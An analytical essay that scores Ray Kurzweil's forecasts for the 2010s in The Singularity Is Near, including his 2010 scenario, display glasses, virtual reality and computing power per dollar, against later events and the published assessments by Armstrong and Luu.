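# Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2010s in The Singularity Is Near, scored against events

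## What the book forecast for the 2010s and who has scored it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who developed early speech-recognition software and has published technology forecasts with specific dates since 1990. The most famous are in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicts human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He defines the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life.

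Both dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially, and that the rate of growth itself rises. Price-performance is, for instance, the computing power that $1,000 buys. A quantity that doubles every T years grows as 2^(t/T). For computing, Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that T also shrinks, which he calls "double" exponential growth. He attributes the growth to feedback, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it leads to another, in that case the transistor. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, as the fifth such stage.

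Nobody can check Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 or 2045 yet, so people who want to know how far to trust them look at his record. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) asks what would follow if Kurzweil turned out right about the long term, "as he was correct so many times in the past". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes Kurzweil's law as the most ambitious and influential attempt to support the strong form of the belief that AI will transform the human condition. The book's forecasts for around 2010 and the decade after it are the part of the argument that can now be checked against events.

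Some of the forecasts are hard to score. Kurzweil predicted that by 2014 the world would make twenty years of progress at the year 2000's rate, and that it would make as much again in the following seven years. This covers all of the 2010s, but it can't be scored because progress in general has no unit of measurement. Only the forecasts about particular technologies are worth scoring.

### Ten forecasts for 2010

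Most of the book's forecasts for the 2010s are on a single page of chapter 6, under the heading "The 2010 Scenario". It describes life at the beginning of the decade, and the next page skips to 2030 and microscopic robots in the brain. Five years after the book came out, Kurzweil (2010) graded forecasts from several of his books in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (the 2010 review, from here on). The 2010 review divides the 2010 scenario into ten forecasts.

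| No. | Forecast for the beginning of the 2010s | Kurzweil's mark, October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computers become "essentially invisible", woven into clothing and embedded in furniture and surroundings | Correct |
| 2 | Computers draw on a "worldwide mesh" of linked devices that together form vast supercomputers and memory banks | Correct |
| 3 | People have very fast wireless internet access at all times | Correct |
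| 4 | Glasses and contact lenses contain displays, and devices project images onto the retina | Essentially correct |
| 5 | Similar tiny devices project sound environments | Correct |
| 6 | High-resolution, full-immersion virtual reality for eye and ear is available at any time | Essentially correct |
| 7 | Augmented reality: displays overlay the real world with guidance and explanations in real time | Correct |
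| 8 | People have real-time translation of foreign languages, "subtitles on the world" | Correct |
| 9 | People use many forms of online information in their daily activities | Correct |
| 10 | Virtual assistants help with searches, chores and transactions, and step in unasked | Partially correct |

That makes seven correct, two essentially correct, one partially correct and none wrong. Kurzweil counts "correct" and "essentially correct" together elsewhere in the review, and by that count the 2010 scenario scores nine out of ten.

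Kurzweil marks a forecast "essentially correct" if it comes true within a few years of its date. For the 2010 scenario he accepts 2011, 2012 or 2013, arguing that the book moves in twenty-year steps and so never meant the exact year. He defends this leniency with the example of a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. They bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, by 2029. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win if a machine first passed in 2033, but argues that his own view of the future would still have been more accurate, because Kapor thought it would take centuries, if it happened at all.

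This argument has some merit, because four years is a small error for a forecast made almost three decades ahead. It is weaker for the 2010 scenario, which Kurzweil wrote around 2004 and published in 2005. Allowing three extra years on a five-year forecast extends it by 60 percent. It is also hard to reconcile with a theory whose main appeal is that it predicts timing. Kurzweil says in the review that he began to study technology trends because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late.

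The other difficulty is that Kurzweil gave these marks in October 2010, before the grace period had ended, so the two marks of "essentially correct" are themselves forecasts. He gave one to displays in glasses because he thought common use likely "over the next couple of years", and the other to virtual reality because the games industry was "rapidly moving in this direction". His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had forecast that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. He argued that this forecast, too, would be met after a short delay, but in that case IBM was already building the machine.

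### Does it exist, or do people use it?

The score depends most on what counts as coming true. A forecast could count as met once the technology exists somewhere (an existence reading), or only when the technology is part of ordinary life (a common-use reading). Kurzweil raises this question under forecast 4, where he admits that his wording is unclear. He writes that displays in glasses existed in 2010 but were not in common use.

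He is inconsistent about whether a technology must be in common use for its forecast to count as correct, and a single standard would have changed one of the following two marks. He marks projected audio (forecast 5) "correct" although the system he cites, which aims sound at one listener on a beam of ultrasound, was "not yet incorporated in consumer products". He points out that ubiquity was not part of the forecast. Virtual assistants (forecast 10) get only "partially correct", partly because the versions with a personality were still experimental and "not yet in common usage".

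Kurzweil's own account of the scenario suggests that he meant common use, since he writes that he was trying to convey "what life will be like" around 2010. His wording, including "our eyeglasses" and "we'll have", supports the same reading. In another passage of the 2005 book, which the engineer and blogger Dan Luu quotes, Kurzweil expects computers to vanish as distinct objects by the end of the decade, so that visiting a website will mean entering a virtual-reality environment. That forecast describes what consumers do, so a laboratory prototype could not satisfy it. Amy Marcott, writing for MIT's alumni association, recalls a 2005 TED talk in which Kurzweil said more bluntly that in 2010 "Computers will disappear."

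A worse problem with the existence reading is that parts of the scenario were already true on that reading before the book went to press, so those parts could not fail. Kurzweil mentions that the US Department of Defense was already training soldiers in virtual reality with similar technology. He also names the ultrasonic sound system that he would cite five years later as proof of forecast 5. Still, Kurzweil defends several of his marks on the existence reading, and scoring the forecasts without it would leave his defense unaddressed.

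### The charts

In the 2010 review, Kurzweil also counts the graphs in his 2005 book as forecasts. He writes that they "are themselves predictions", since he uses the past growth they plot to claim that growth will continue. He updates the graphs to 2008, finds them on track, and calls the forecasts implicit in them perhaps his most important.

The forecasts of price-performance and capacity are the closest to the theory. Kurzweil says the law of accelerating returns covers only these and cannot predict which company, project or technical standard will win in the market. Forecasting that people will wear displays in their glasses also requires assumptions about what manufacturers will build and what customers will tolerate, which the law does not cover. The 2010 scenario could therefore fail even if the law held, or come true even if the law failed. A score based only on gadgets would test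 Kurzweil's sense of products more than his theory.

Some of the chart forecasts have their own dates. According to a timeline that the German computer magazine Computerwoche printed beside an interview with Kurzweil, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second (cps, the book's unit of computing power) in 2020.

### Where the 86 percent comes from

The best-known figure for Kurzweil's accuracy, 86 percent, comes from the part of his 2010 review on the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It does not cover the 2005 book. Kurzweil counts 147 forecasts for 2009 and marks 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The correct and essentially correct forecasts total 127, or 86 percent.

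In January of the same year he had counted 108 forecasts for 2009 in the same book and claimed 102 of them, or 94 percent, as successes. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later tested the claim and counted 172 forecasts in the book. The forecasts are written as continuous prose, so the total depends on how the reader divides the text. The division also affects the percentage, because if four sentences depend on one invention, its failure can count once or four times.

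As people repeated the figure, they stopped mentioning the book it came from. Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, describing the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", as though there were no others. For the 2005 book, the figure is evidence only of how Kurzweil grades his own predictions. The journalist John Rennie had complained about that grading in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

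### What outsiders found

Armstrong published his first results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Volunteers rated the 172 forecasts for 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The nine volunteers Armstrong recruited gave 42 percent of their ratings to the two "true" grades and 46 percent to the two "false" ones. A separate group, which Malo Bourgon organised through the site Youtopia, gave them 30 percent and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

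A score of 42 percent is hard to judge. Armstrong calls even 30 percent far better than chance, but nobody has worked out what score chance would produce, and some forecasts are much easier than others. One volunteer gave the example of Kurzweil's forecast that long-distance travel would use intelligent roads while local roads would still be mostly conventional. These are separate items on the list, so the volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a prediction that had failed.

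In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements drawn from the same book's forecasts for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers returned ratings, and 24 of them rated the full list. Kurzweil did much worse this time. About half of all ratings were "false" and another 15 percent were "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" each made up roughly 12 percent. Five statements received only "false" ratings, including the forecast that phone calls would routinely have three-dimensional images sent through displays at the eye. Armstrong remarked that virtual reality forecasts had hurt Kurzweil's score badly.

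He had told the volunteers to judge the forecasts against the world of 2019, not the world at the time of scoring. This mattered because, as one reader pointed out, the forecasts that most teaching and most meetings would be remote had gone from false to true within months because of a pandemic.

Luu objects to how Armstrong added up the votes. Volunteers could skip forecasts, so the pooled total reflects who rated which forecasts as well as how good the forecasts were. This is a serious problem for the 2013 numbers, since by Luu's count the 506 ratings amount to about three people rating the whole list. It matters less for the 2020 numbers, because the 3,078 ratings cover 86 percent of the possible pairs of volunteer and forecast, and the result stayed the same to two significant figures when Armstrong left out the four volunteers who had chosen which forecasts to rate. Luu's other objection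 still holds, that if 12 percent of votes were "true", it doesn't follow that 12 percent of forecasts were. When Luu averaged the votes for each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true".

Luu's own score is lower than either of Armstrong's. In 2022 he scored each item on the list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited from Wikipedia, using the version online at the time. Of the 59 forecasts he could rate, he found four correct, or 7 percent. Counting three doubtful cases as correct would make it 7 of 62.

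Luu counts a forecast that joins two things with "and" as wrong if either fails. He marked the forecast of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books wrong for 2009 because only the book-sized ones had arrived. The few forecasts he marked correct tend to be unambitious, such as the forecast that there would be no global economic collapse. He declined to rate the forecasts about how many calculations per second a given sum would buy, because he considers raw operations a poor measure of a computer, though he called one of these forecasts technically true. The 7 percent therefore excludes the forecasts that most directly test Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Luu also disputes the curve fits behind Kurzweil's exponentials.

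### What these scores can say about the 2005 book

None of these assessments covers the 2010 scenario in *The Singularity Is Near*. Armstrong's volunteers rated only Kurzweil's 1999 book. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses that book as one of its five case studies. Luu's list runs from a voice typewriter forecast for 1985 to the forecasts for 2019, but none of its items comes from the 2010 scenario itself.

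No outside count of how many of the 2005 book's own forecasts came true has come to light. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the book's twentieth anniversary, uses the LessWrong score of the 1999 claims to discuss Kurzweil's record. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* calls the 2005 book "worryingly accurate", and David Honigmann's *Spectator* review of the 2024 sequel complains that parts of it "run a victory lap" on the earlier predictions, but neither includes a count.

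The older scores do carry over in one respect, because several things in the 2010 scenario had appeared in the 1999 book with a later date. The list that Luu marked gives 2019 as the date for computers embedded in furniture, walls and clothing, and for virtual reality through glasses and contact lenses that beam images to the retina. In the 2005 book Kurzweil moved both up to about 2010. Luu judged that computers were still not embedded in ordinary household objects in 2019. If that is right, the 2010 forecast for them was probably wrong too, at least if it meant they would be in common use.

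The overlap stops there. Constant wireless access, online information in daily life and translation on a phone were easier to predict in 2005 than in 1999, because 2010 was only five years away. A low score for the older book is therefore no reason to score these forecasts lower.

### The scoring rule

In the following sections, each forecast gets two marks, one on the existence reading and one on the common-use reading. A technology that only soldiers, researchers or a few enthusiasts have does not count as being in common use.

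Each mark gives the earliest of three dates by which the forecast had come true: the end of 2010, the end of 2013 or the end of 2019. A forecast that missed all three is marked "not in the decade". The first date is the scenario's own, and the second allows for Kurzweil's full grace period, which has ended, so its outcomes are known. The third allows for a defence made by some readers of Armstrong's 2020 results, that Kurzweil predicts the right events but dates them about ten years too early. The 2005 book also gives some support for this date. A few pages after the 2010 scenario, Kurzweil predicts that people will change their bodies at will in full-immersion virtual environments in the second decade of the century.

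A forecast that gives its own date is judged at that date. For example, the claim that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second (cps) in 2020 is judged by how much computing power $1,000 bought that year.

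## Wearable computers, displays in glasses and virtual reality

In the 2010 scenario, Kurzweil puts computers into clothes, furniture and eyeglasses. He mentions cell phones once, as something manufacturers had started to build into clothing. People got smartphones instead, and much of the argument about his record for 2010 is over how much credit he should get for them.

### Did computers disappear?

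Kurzweil's remark that computers would disappear by 2010 comes from a TED talk he gave in February 2005, some months before the book came out. In *Prediction*, Marcott (2010) quotes him as saying, "They'll be so small, they'll be embedded in our clothing, in our environment." Kurzweil also predicted that images written directly onto the retina would provide virtual reality and that people would interact with virtual personalities. According to Marcott, he expected most of these trends to mature fully only in 2029, but the book's 2010 scenario does not include this qualification.

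John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, opened his December 2010 critique in IEEE Spectrum with the same TED talk. The claim is literally false, since computers had not disappeared. It could be read loosely to mean that computing would spread from the desktop machine to phones, tablets, cars and clothes, but Rennie pointed out that this was well under way before Kurzweil spoke. Microsoft had released versions of Windows for pocket computers and tablets in 2000 and 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones came out in 2002, so some of the TED audience may already have been carrying such devices. Rennie wrote that the loose reading reduces the forecast to digital devices getting smarter, smaller and more popular. He thought this typical of Kurzweil, whose clearest successes often lack originality and whose other forecasts have so many loopholes that they "border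 on the unfalsifiable".

According to a note IEEE Spectrum's editors added on December 30, Kurzweil's objection began with the word "foolproof" and emphasized it. Rennie had never used the word; an editor put it into the article after Rennie checked the edits. Kurzweil's complaint was therefore fair, but the magazine was responsible for the word, not Rennie.

Kurzweil defends himself more fully in the 2010 review. It is dated October 2010 but mentions a Samsung announcement from that December. According to *Kurzweil Part 2* (2011), a blog post that sides with Rennie, Kurzweil published the review as a follow-up to Rennie's article. He accuses unnamed critics of picking out his failures and ignoring the rest. He also says they count only devices sold as "personal computers", although iPods and phones are personal computers too.

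Kurzweil forecast computers woven into clothing. A phone is a computer, as he says, but a phone in a shirt pocket is not woven into the shirt. Most of his evidence on clothing is similar, consisting of devices in pockets or hanging from belt loops and iPod nanos clipped to blouses. He contrasts these with the bulky computers he says people carried under their arms in "the early '00 years", when he made the forecast. He says almost the same about a forecast in the 1999 book, but with "the 1990s" as the period. The description fits the 1990s reasonably well, but by 2004 the devices on Rennie's list had been on sale for years.

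The review's market figures are better evidence. Kurzweil cites VDC Research, a market research firm, for 500 million processors sold into the wearable market in 2009, about 25 million of them embedded in clothing, or one for every 270 people on Earth. The same firm counted 3.8 billion embedded processors shipped that year and 30 to 100 in a typical home. So computers were embedded in people's surroundings, though microprocessors already controlled car engines and household appliances long before 2005.

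Clothing with embedded computers never became common. Google and Levi's released a denim jacket with a touch-sensitive sleeve in 2017, but few people bought one. Wrist-worn devices were more popular, and the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that about one in five American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. The forecast of embedded computers was therefore correct by 2010 if it meant only that they would exist, but wrong for the whole decade if it meant that they would be in common use.

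Rennie's argument works against the evidence that people carry computers in their pockets. It is weaker against the rest of the scenario, because some of the forecasts were neither vague nor already true in ordinary life. In 2005 almost nobody wore glasses that projected images onto the retina, and anyone could check in 2010 whether people did. The loopholes Rennie complains about come mostly from how Kurzweil graded his forecasts afterward.

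### Wireless access, online information and the mesh

Kurzweil did best when he forecast very fast wireless internet access "at all times" without naming a device. His evidence in 2010 was a single sentence saying that people walk around with phones that are always online, which was then true of a minority. Pew found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, 56 percent in May 2013 and 81 percent in early 2019. Networks were changing too, and Verizon switched on its first 4G service, in 38 American cities, in December 2010. Even *Kurzweil Part 2* concedes that wireless had taken off, though it complains of dead spots and more cables than ever.

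Constant wireless access thus came into common use by the end of 2013, within Kurzweil's grace period. This score depends on taking "we" to mean people in rich countries, which favors him, since mobile broadband reached most of the world later. The forecast was good, but it wasn't daring, since phone companies were already selling 3G when it was published in 2005. The blogger's complaint that "everyone was predicting" such things is about the 1999 book, but it applies more strongly to the 2005 forecast.

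The forecast that people would have access to many forms of online information in daily life was even easier to meet. Kurzweil argues that this was not yet true when he wrote, because going online meant interrupting the day's routine to sit down at a computer. By 2010 hundreds of thousands of phone applications helped people find their way, locate friends and shop. But about two thirds of American adults already used the internet in 2005, and about three quarters did in 2010. The forecast passes on both readings by 2010, and it was close to passing when the book was published.

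The forecast of a worldwide mesh is harder to score. Kurzweil writes that "we now call" the mesh the cloud, and he marks the forecast correct because people were moving their files and computing there. In the book, however, the linked devices act as the servers, so the mesh pools their spare capacity. The cloud is close to the opposite, because a few companies own the servers, in very large data centers, and everybody else's devices use them.

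Something like Kurzweil's mesh had existed since 1999, when SETI@home began using the idle time of volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. But it and its successors remained a hobby. By the book's own definition, the mesh therefore passes if the forecast required only that it exist, and fails if it required common use. Someone who regards the location of the servers as a technical detail would put common use at 2013, by which time phone owners routinely kept their mail and photographs in data centers. That reading has some basis, since Kurzweil says his theory can't predict technical standards, but the particular arrangement he chose to describe didn't come into common use.

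### Displays in glasses, worked in full

This forecast covers both glasses and contact lenses. If it requires only that the devices exist, the glasses easily meet it, since soldiers were already training with similar displays when the book came out. Elsewhere in the review, Kurzweil lists Microvision's wearable displays, retinal displays that the US Army's Stryker Brigade had used for several years, and Japanese models from Brother and NEC.

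The contact lenses were much further behind. Marcott quotes Chris Grayson, a reader on the TED forum, who cited a University of Washington lens with a built-in LED display. In 2011 the researchers reported testing such a lens, with a one-pixel display, on rabbits. The existence mark here is based on the glasses alone, which again favors Kurzweil.

Kurzweil's own timing provides a test for common use. He expected it "over the next couple of years" as computer games moved toward three-dimensional, full-immersion environments. Grayson would accept a delay of a year or two in reaching the consumer market, so both men were thinking of about 2012.

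By the end of 2012 Google had demonstrated Glass, a spectacle frame with a small screen above the right eye, but the public could not buy it. In 2013 Google sold it for $1,500 to developers and other people it had selected. It opened sales to the American public in May 2014 and ended them in January 2015. The best-known display glasses of the decade therefore missed Kurzweil's forecast of a couple of years, reached a small number of enthusiasts within his grace period and left the consumer market soon after that period ended.

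Glass also had little to do with games. Kurzweil was partly right about the games industry, since a startup called Oculus raised about $2.4 million from the public in 2012 to develop a gaming headset. But finished products didn't go on sale until 2016, when the Oculus Rift cost $599, the HTC Vive $799 and Sony's PlayStation VR $399. These were goggles that shut out the room, not eyeglasses. Even if they count, the forecast still fails, because few people had them. Sony announced that it had sold 5 million PlayStation VR headsets by the end of 2019, when more than 100 million people had bought the console it plugs into, so even among those buyers only about one in twenty had the headset. On the games platform Steam, Valve's survey of its users' computers found a headset on roughly 1 percent of them.

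The product that came closest to Kurzweil's forecast was Focals, from the Canadian company North. They looked like ordinary glasses and used a tiny laser to project text and directions into the wearer's eye. North started selling them in 2019 and stopped the following year, when Google bought the company. Displays in glasses therefore score "not in the decade" for common use, and would under any reasonable way of counting.

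Smart glasses eventually found buyers. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Most of these have a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. Meta began selling a $799 model with a screen in the right lens in September 2025, and in January 2026 it postponed the launch outside the United States because it had too few to sell. Full headsets, such as Apple's Vision Pro, which cost $3,499 at its 2024 launch, and Meta's cheaper Quest line, remain a minority product. Display contact lenses are further from reaching the market. Mojo Vision, whose chief executive briefly wore a working prototype in 2022, stopped developing its lens in January 2023, and other companies were still building prototypes in 2025.

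Some defenders would allow Kurzweil ten extra years for his forecasts to come true. Even that isn't enough for display glasses, which people could buy in early 2026 but few owned.

### Sound and virtual reality

The forecast that "similar tiny devices" would project sound environments is so vague that its meaning depends on Kurzweil's examples, all of which deliver sound without an ordinary earphone. In the book he mentions clothing that projects sound to the ears, a music player and an army helmet that vibrate the skull, and ultrasonic beams that only one person can hear. He suggests that several beams aimed at a wall could produce surround sound without speakers.

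They also all existed in 2005, so the forecast could not fail if it meant only that they would exist. Besides the ultrasonic loudspeaker, Kurzweil cites only a phone chip from Audience, a company he discloses that he advises. The chip removes background noise from calls, which is unrelated to projecting sound.

By 2019 bone-conduction headphones had a following among runners, and directional speakers were still a specialty item. Wireless earbuds, which are tiny and worn for hours, were very common. If they count, projected audio was in common use by 2019, but then the wired earphones that came with every iPod in 2005 should arguably count too. Going by Kurzweil's examples, projected audio did not come into common use in the 2010s.

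Kurzweil expected the displays, sound devices and fast wireless connection he had forecast to provide high-resolution, full-immersion virtual reality "at any time". People did not wear the displays, so they could not have this virtual reality either.

Kurzweil cited Kinect, Microsoft's camera for controlling games with body movements, and three-dimensional television as evidence that immersive virtual reality was on its way. Neither turned out to be a step toward it. Kinect sold in the tens of millions, but its players still looked at a television across the room, and three-dimensional television gave the picture depth without surrounding the viewer. The last major manufacturers dropped 3D from their televisions in 2017, and Microsoft stopped making Kinect the same year. Virtual reality arrived instead through headsets, which used screens and motion sensors that phone manufacturers had made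 cheap.

Whether full-immersion virtual reality passes on the existence reading depends on the words "at any time". The army had immersive simulators before 2005, but soldiers could use them only when the training schedule allowed. The 2016 headsets needed a cable to a computer or console. In May 2019, Oculus released the $399 Quest, which has its own processor and tracks the wearer's movements without outside equipment. It let people enter a reasonably sharp virtual world more or less whenever and wherever they liked. Full-immersion virtual reality therefore passes on the existence reading by the end of 2019, but sales were too low for it to count as being in common use.

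The book's related forecast, that people would change their bodies at will in virtual reality during the 2010s, did better. Kurzweil had tried an early version at a TED conference in 2001, when magnetic sensors in his clothes let him sing as an animated young woman named Ramona. Since 2017, anyone with a headset has been able to do much the same in VRChat, an online world where users choose or build their own bodies. It is a pastime for enthusiasts, but the forecast was correct because Kurzweil wrote only that people would be able to do this in the 2010s.

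### Augmented reality, and whether the phone counts

Kurzweil gives two examples of augmented reality in the book that he leaves out of the review. A retinal display might show its wearer that the man approaching is Dr. John Smith, director of the ABC Institute, whom the wearer last saw at a conference six months ago. Or it might identify the Time-Life Building and show that the wearer's meeting is on the tenth floor. In both cases the display is already in view and the information appears without the wearer asking for it.

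Kurzweil marked this forecast correct because augmented reality had just become popular in phone applications. In 2010, these applications could label a building or a restaurant when the user pointed the camera at it. Researchers at Columbia University had gone further in 1997 with a head-worn display, run by a computer in a backpack, that labeled the buildings on campus. If a forecast counts as true once the technology exists, the building example had come true eight years before the book.

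Identifying people, as in Kurzweil's Dr. Smith example, proved harder, for reasons unrelated to processing power. Google announced in 2013 that it would not approve face-recognition applications for Glass because of privacy concerns. In 2024 two Harvard students demonstrated, as a warning, that Meta's camera glasses linked to a face-search website could identify strangers on the street, with the results appearing on a phone.

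Augmented reality became popular for entertainment, whereas Kurzweil had forecast "real-time guidance and explanations". Hundreds of millions of people downloaded *Pokémon Go* in 2016, and Snapchat users added cartoon ears to their faces. Google Maps added walking directions over the camera view in 2019, but people mostly kept following the blue dot on the map. If the forecast is read as requiring common use, it fails for augmented reality in the 2010s.

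Kurzweil's defenders could reply that he predicted the functions correctly but got the device wrong. Phones supplied the wireless access, the online information, the labels on buildings and the private sound, and it hardly matters whether the chip is in a pocket or a glasses frame. This reply has some merit, since the law of accelerating returns is not meant to predict which products will succeed.

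The argument that smartphones fulfilled these forecasts works only where a phone can perform the predicted function. It can for wireless access and online information. Kurzweil named no device for either, and the phone counts fully toward their scores. The argument fails for the Dr. Smith example, because nobody can hold up a phone to a colleague's face to identify him without revealing that they don't know who he is. Invisible computing does worst, since the smartphone became perhaps the most looked-at object in most people's lives.

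The packaging also matters because Kurzweil says the purpose of forecasting is to time inventions. Rennie warned that anyone who had built a business on the older book's dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could be in trouble. A company that started making display glasses in 2005 to meet the demand expected in 2010 would have had the same problem.

Each date in the table below refers to the end of that year. On the existence reading, the forecasts marked "Already true in 2005" could not fail, so only those about wireless access and virtual reality are real tests.

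| No. | Forecast | Existence reading | Common-use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedded, invisible computers | 2010 (already true in 2005) | Not in the decade |
| 2 | Worldwide mesh | 2010 (already true in 2005) | Not in the decade |
| 3 | Constant fast wireless access | 2010 | 2013 |
| 4 | Displays in glasses and contact lenses | 2010 (glasses only; already true in 2005) | Not in the decade |
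| 5 | Projected audio | 2010 (already true in 2005) | Not in the decade |
| 6 | Full-immersion virtual reality at any time | 2019 | Not in the decade |
| 7 | Augmented reality | 2010 (already true in 2005) | Not in the decade |
| 9 | Online information in daily life | 2010 (already true in 2005) | 2010 |

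## Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, in chapter 3 of the 2005 book, test the law of accelerating returns more directly than his forecasts about glasses and clothing do:

- Supercomputers reach 10^16 cps early in the 2010s.
- $1,000 buys 10^16 cps by 2025, according to the book's main chart.
- Special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet bring that date forward to around 2020.
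- $1,000 buys 10^13 bits of memory by around 2018.

Kurzweil chose 10^16 calculations per second (cps) as the processing power of a human brain. He scaled up from estimates for parts of the brain that researchers had already imitated in software. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions per second to do the work of a piece of retina weighing 0.02 grams. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. A similar estimate from the hearing system also gave 10^14, and one from the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil raised the figure to 10^16 to be conservative. A machine with that much processing power would not necessarily be intelligent.

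### Supercomputers

The supercomputer forecast came true on time. Japan's K computer reached 10.51 quadrillion operations per second, just over 10^16, in the November 2011 edition of TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines. The ranking's test requires 64-bit arithmetic, so the forecast holds even on a strict definition of a calculation. The K computer was four times as fast as its nearest competitor, but two American machines passed 10^16 in 2012, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual project.

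The forecast was cautious by Kurzweil's standards, since in his 1999 book he had predicted twice that speed by 2009. It also specified no price, so a government could meet it by buying more processors, and the K computer had 705,024 processor cores. His forecasts of how much computing $1,000 would buy are a better test of the theory.

### How fast computing had to improve

Kurzweil put the personal computers of 2005 at a little over 10^9 cps. Reaching 10^16 cps from there takes a 10^7-fold improvement, or just over 23 doublings. Computing power would have to double about every 10 months to get there by 2025, or about every 8 months to get there by 2020.

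Kurzweil's own computers had not improved that fast. In the book he compares the IBM machine he used as a student in 1967 with the $2,000 computer he owned in 2004, and finds 24 doublings of price-performance in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. He adds that counting memory and better software would shorten the doubling time. But the forecast relies mainly on his claim that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two in the middle and about one by 2005.

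The doubling times others have measured since then are longer than a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same figure in November 2026. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then grew at about Kurzweil's rate while buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

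Older series show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 and estimates that their performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. It also lists earlier estimates for comparison, including a doubling time of 4.4 years. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but these series don't support the idea that the doubling time was falling below a year.

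### What $1,000 bought in 2020 and 2025

The 2025 date assumed general-purpose processors. Kurzweil thought that special-purpose chips, like the graphics chips already used in video games, could improve price-performance a thousandfold and bring the date forward by about eight years. This was one of his better predictions, since graphics chips became the standard hardware for AI. A graphics card is therefore the kind of hardware he proposed for the 2020 forecast, but using one to test the 2025 forecast is generous to him.

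His other shortcut was to borrow idle machines, because he believed that at least 99 percent of the computing capacity on the internet went unused. In the spring of 2020, volunteers lent Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, enough computers to exceed 10^18 operations per second. But that capacity went to the project's researchers, and someone with $1,000 to spend on a computer had no practical way to use it.

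The test uses two Nvidia gaming cards. The RTX 3080 came out in September 2020 at $699, and the table scales its performance up to $1,000. The RTX 5080 came out in January 2025 at $999. The forecast for both was 10^16.

| What counts as a calculation | $1,000 in 2020 | $1,000 in 2025 | Shortfall in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit operation | 4.3 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 180 times |
| One 8-bit operation | 3.4 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 22 times |
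| One 4-bit operation | 6.8 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 11 times |
| One 4-bit operation, including those the chip skips | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 6 times |
| One bit of one operation | 2.7 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 3 times |

Bit width is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers at once. The fourth row uses Nvidia's advertised figure, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The last row multiplies each operation by its bit width, as Epoch AI does to compare chips.

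The size of the miss depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. Combining the last two allowances brings the RTX 5080 to about 7 × 10^15 cps per $1,000, and AMD's cheaper RX 9070 XT, at its list price of $599, just past 10^16, which would meet the forecast. But the forecast starts from the 10^9 cps of a 2005 computer, which counts whole instructions, mostly on 32-bit numbers. If each bit counts as a calculation in 2025, it should also count in 2005, which raises the target 32-fold.

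The 8-bit row is easier to defend, because AI programs run well on 8-bit numbers and nobody thinks neurons are accurate to 32 bits. By that measure, $1,000 would already have bought more than Moravec's 10^14 in 2020. But Kurzweil chose 10^16 for his dated forecasts, and even in 2025 $1,000 bought only 1/22 of that.

Data-center chips don't change the result. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, by Epoch AI's figures. Google's TPU v6e did best, at 3.6 × 10^15, but that figure is based on the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, and outsiders couldn't buy the chip at that price.

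Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out that comparisons like these ignore the cost of electricity and cooling, and that better software often makes the same chip much more useful. Leaving out electricity and cooling makes Kurzweil's forecast look more accurate. Software gains would help his case if they counted, but his forecast was about calculations per second, which better software doesn't increase.

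Kurzweil deserves some credit for forecasting the overall rise. Computing power at a given price rose from 10^9 cps in 2005 to 5.6 × 10^13 in 2025, nearly 16 doublings, or one every 15 months, which is faster than he had seen in his own computers. Much of the gain came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, which cost $599 in late 2006, performed about 3.5 × 10^11 32-bit operations per second. From that card to the RTX 5080, price-performance doubled only about every 2.7 years.

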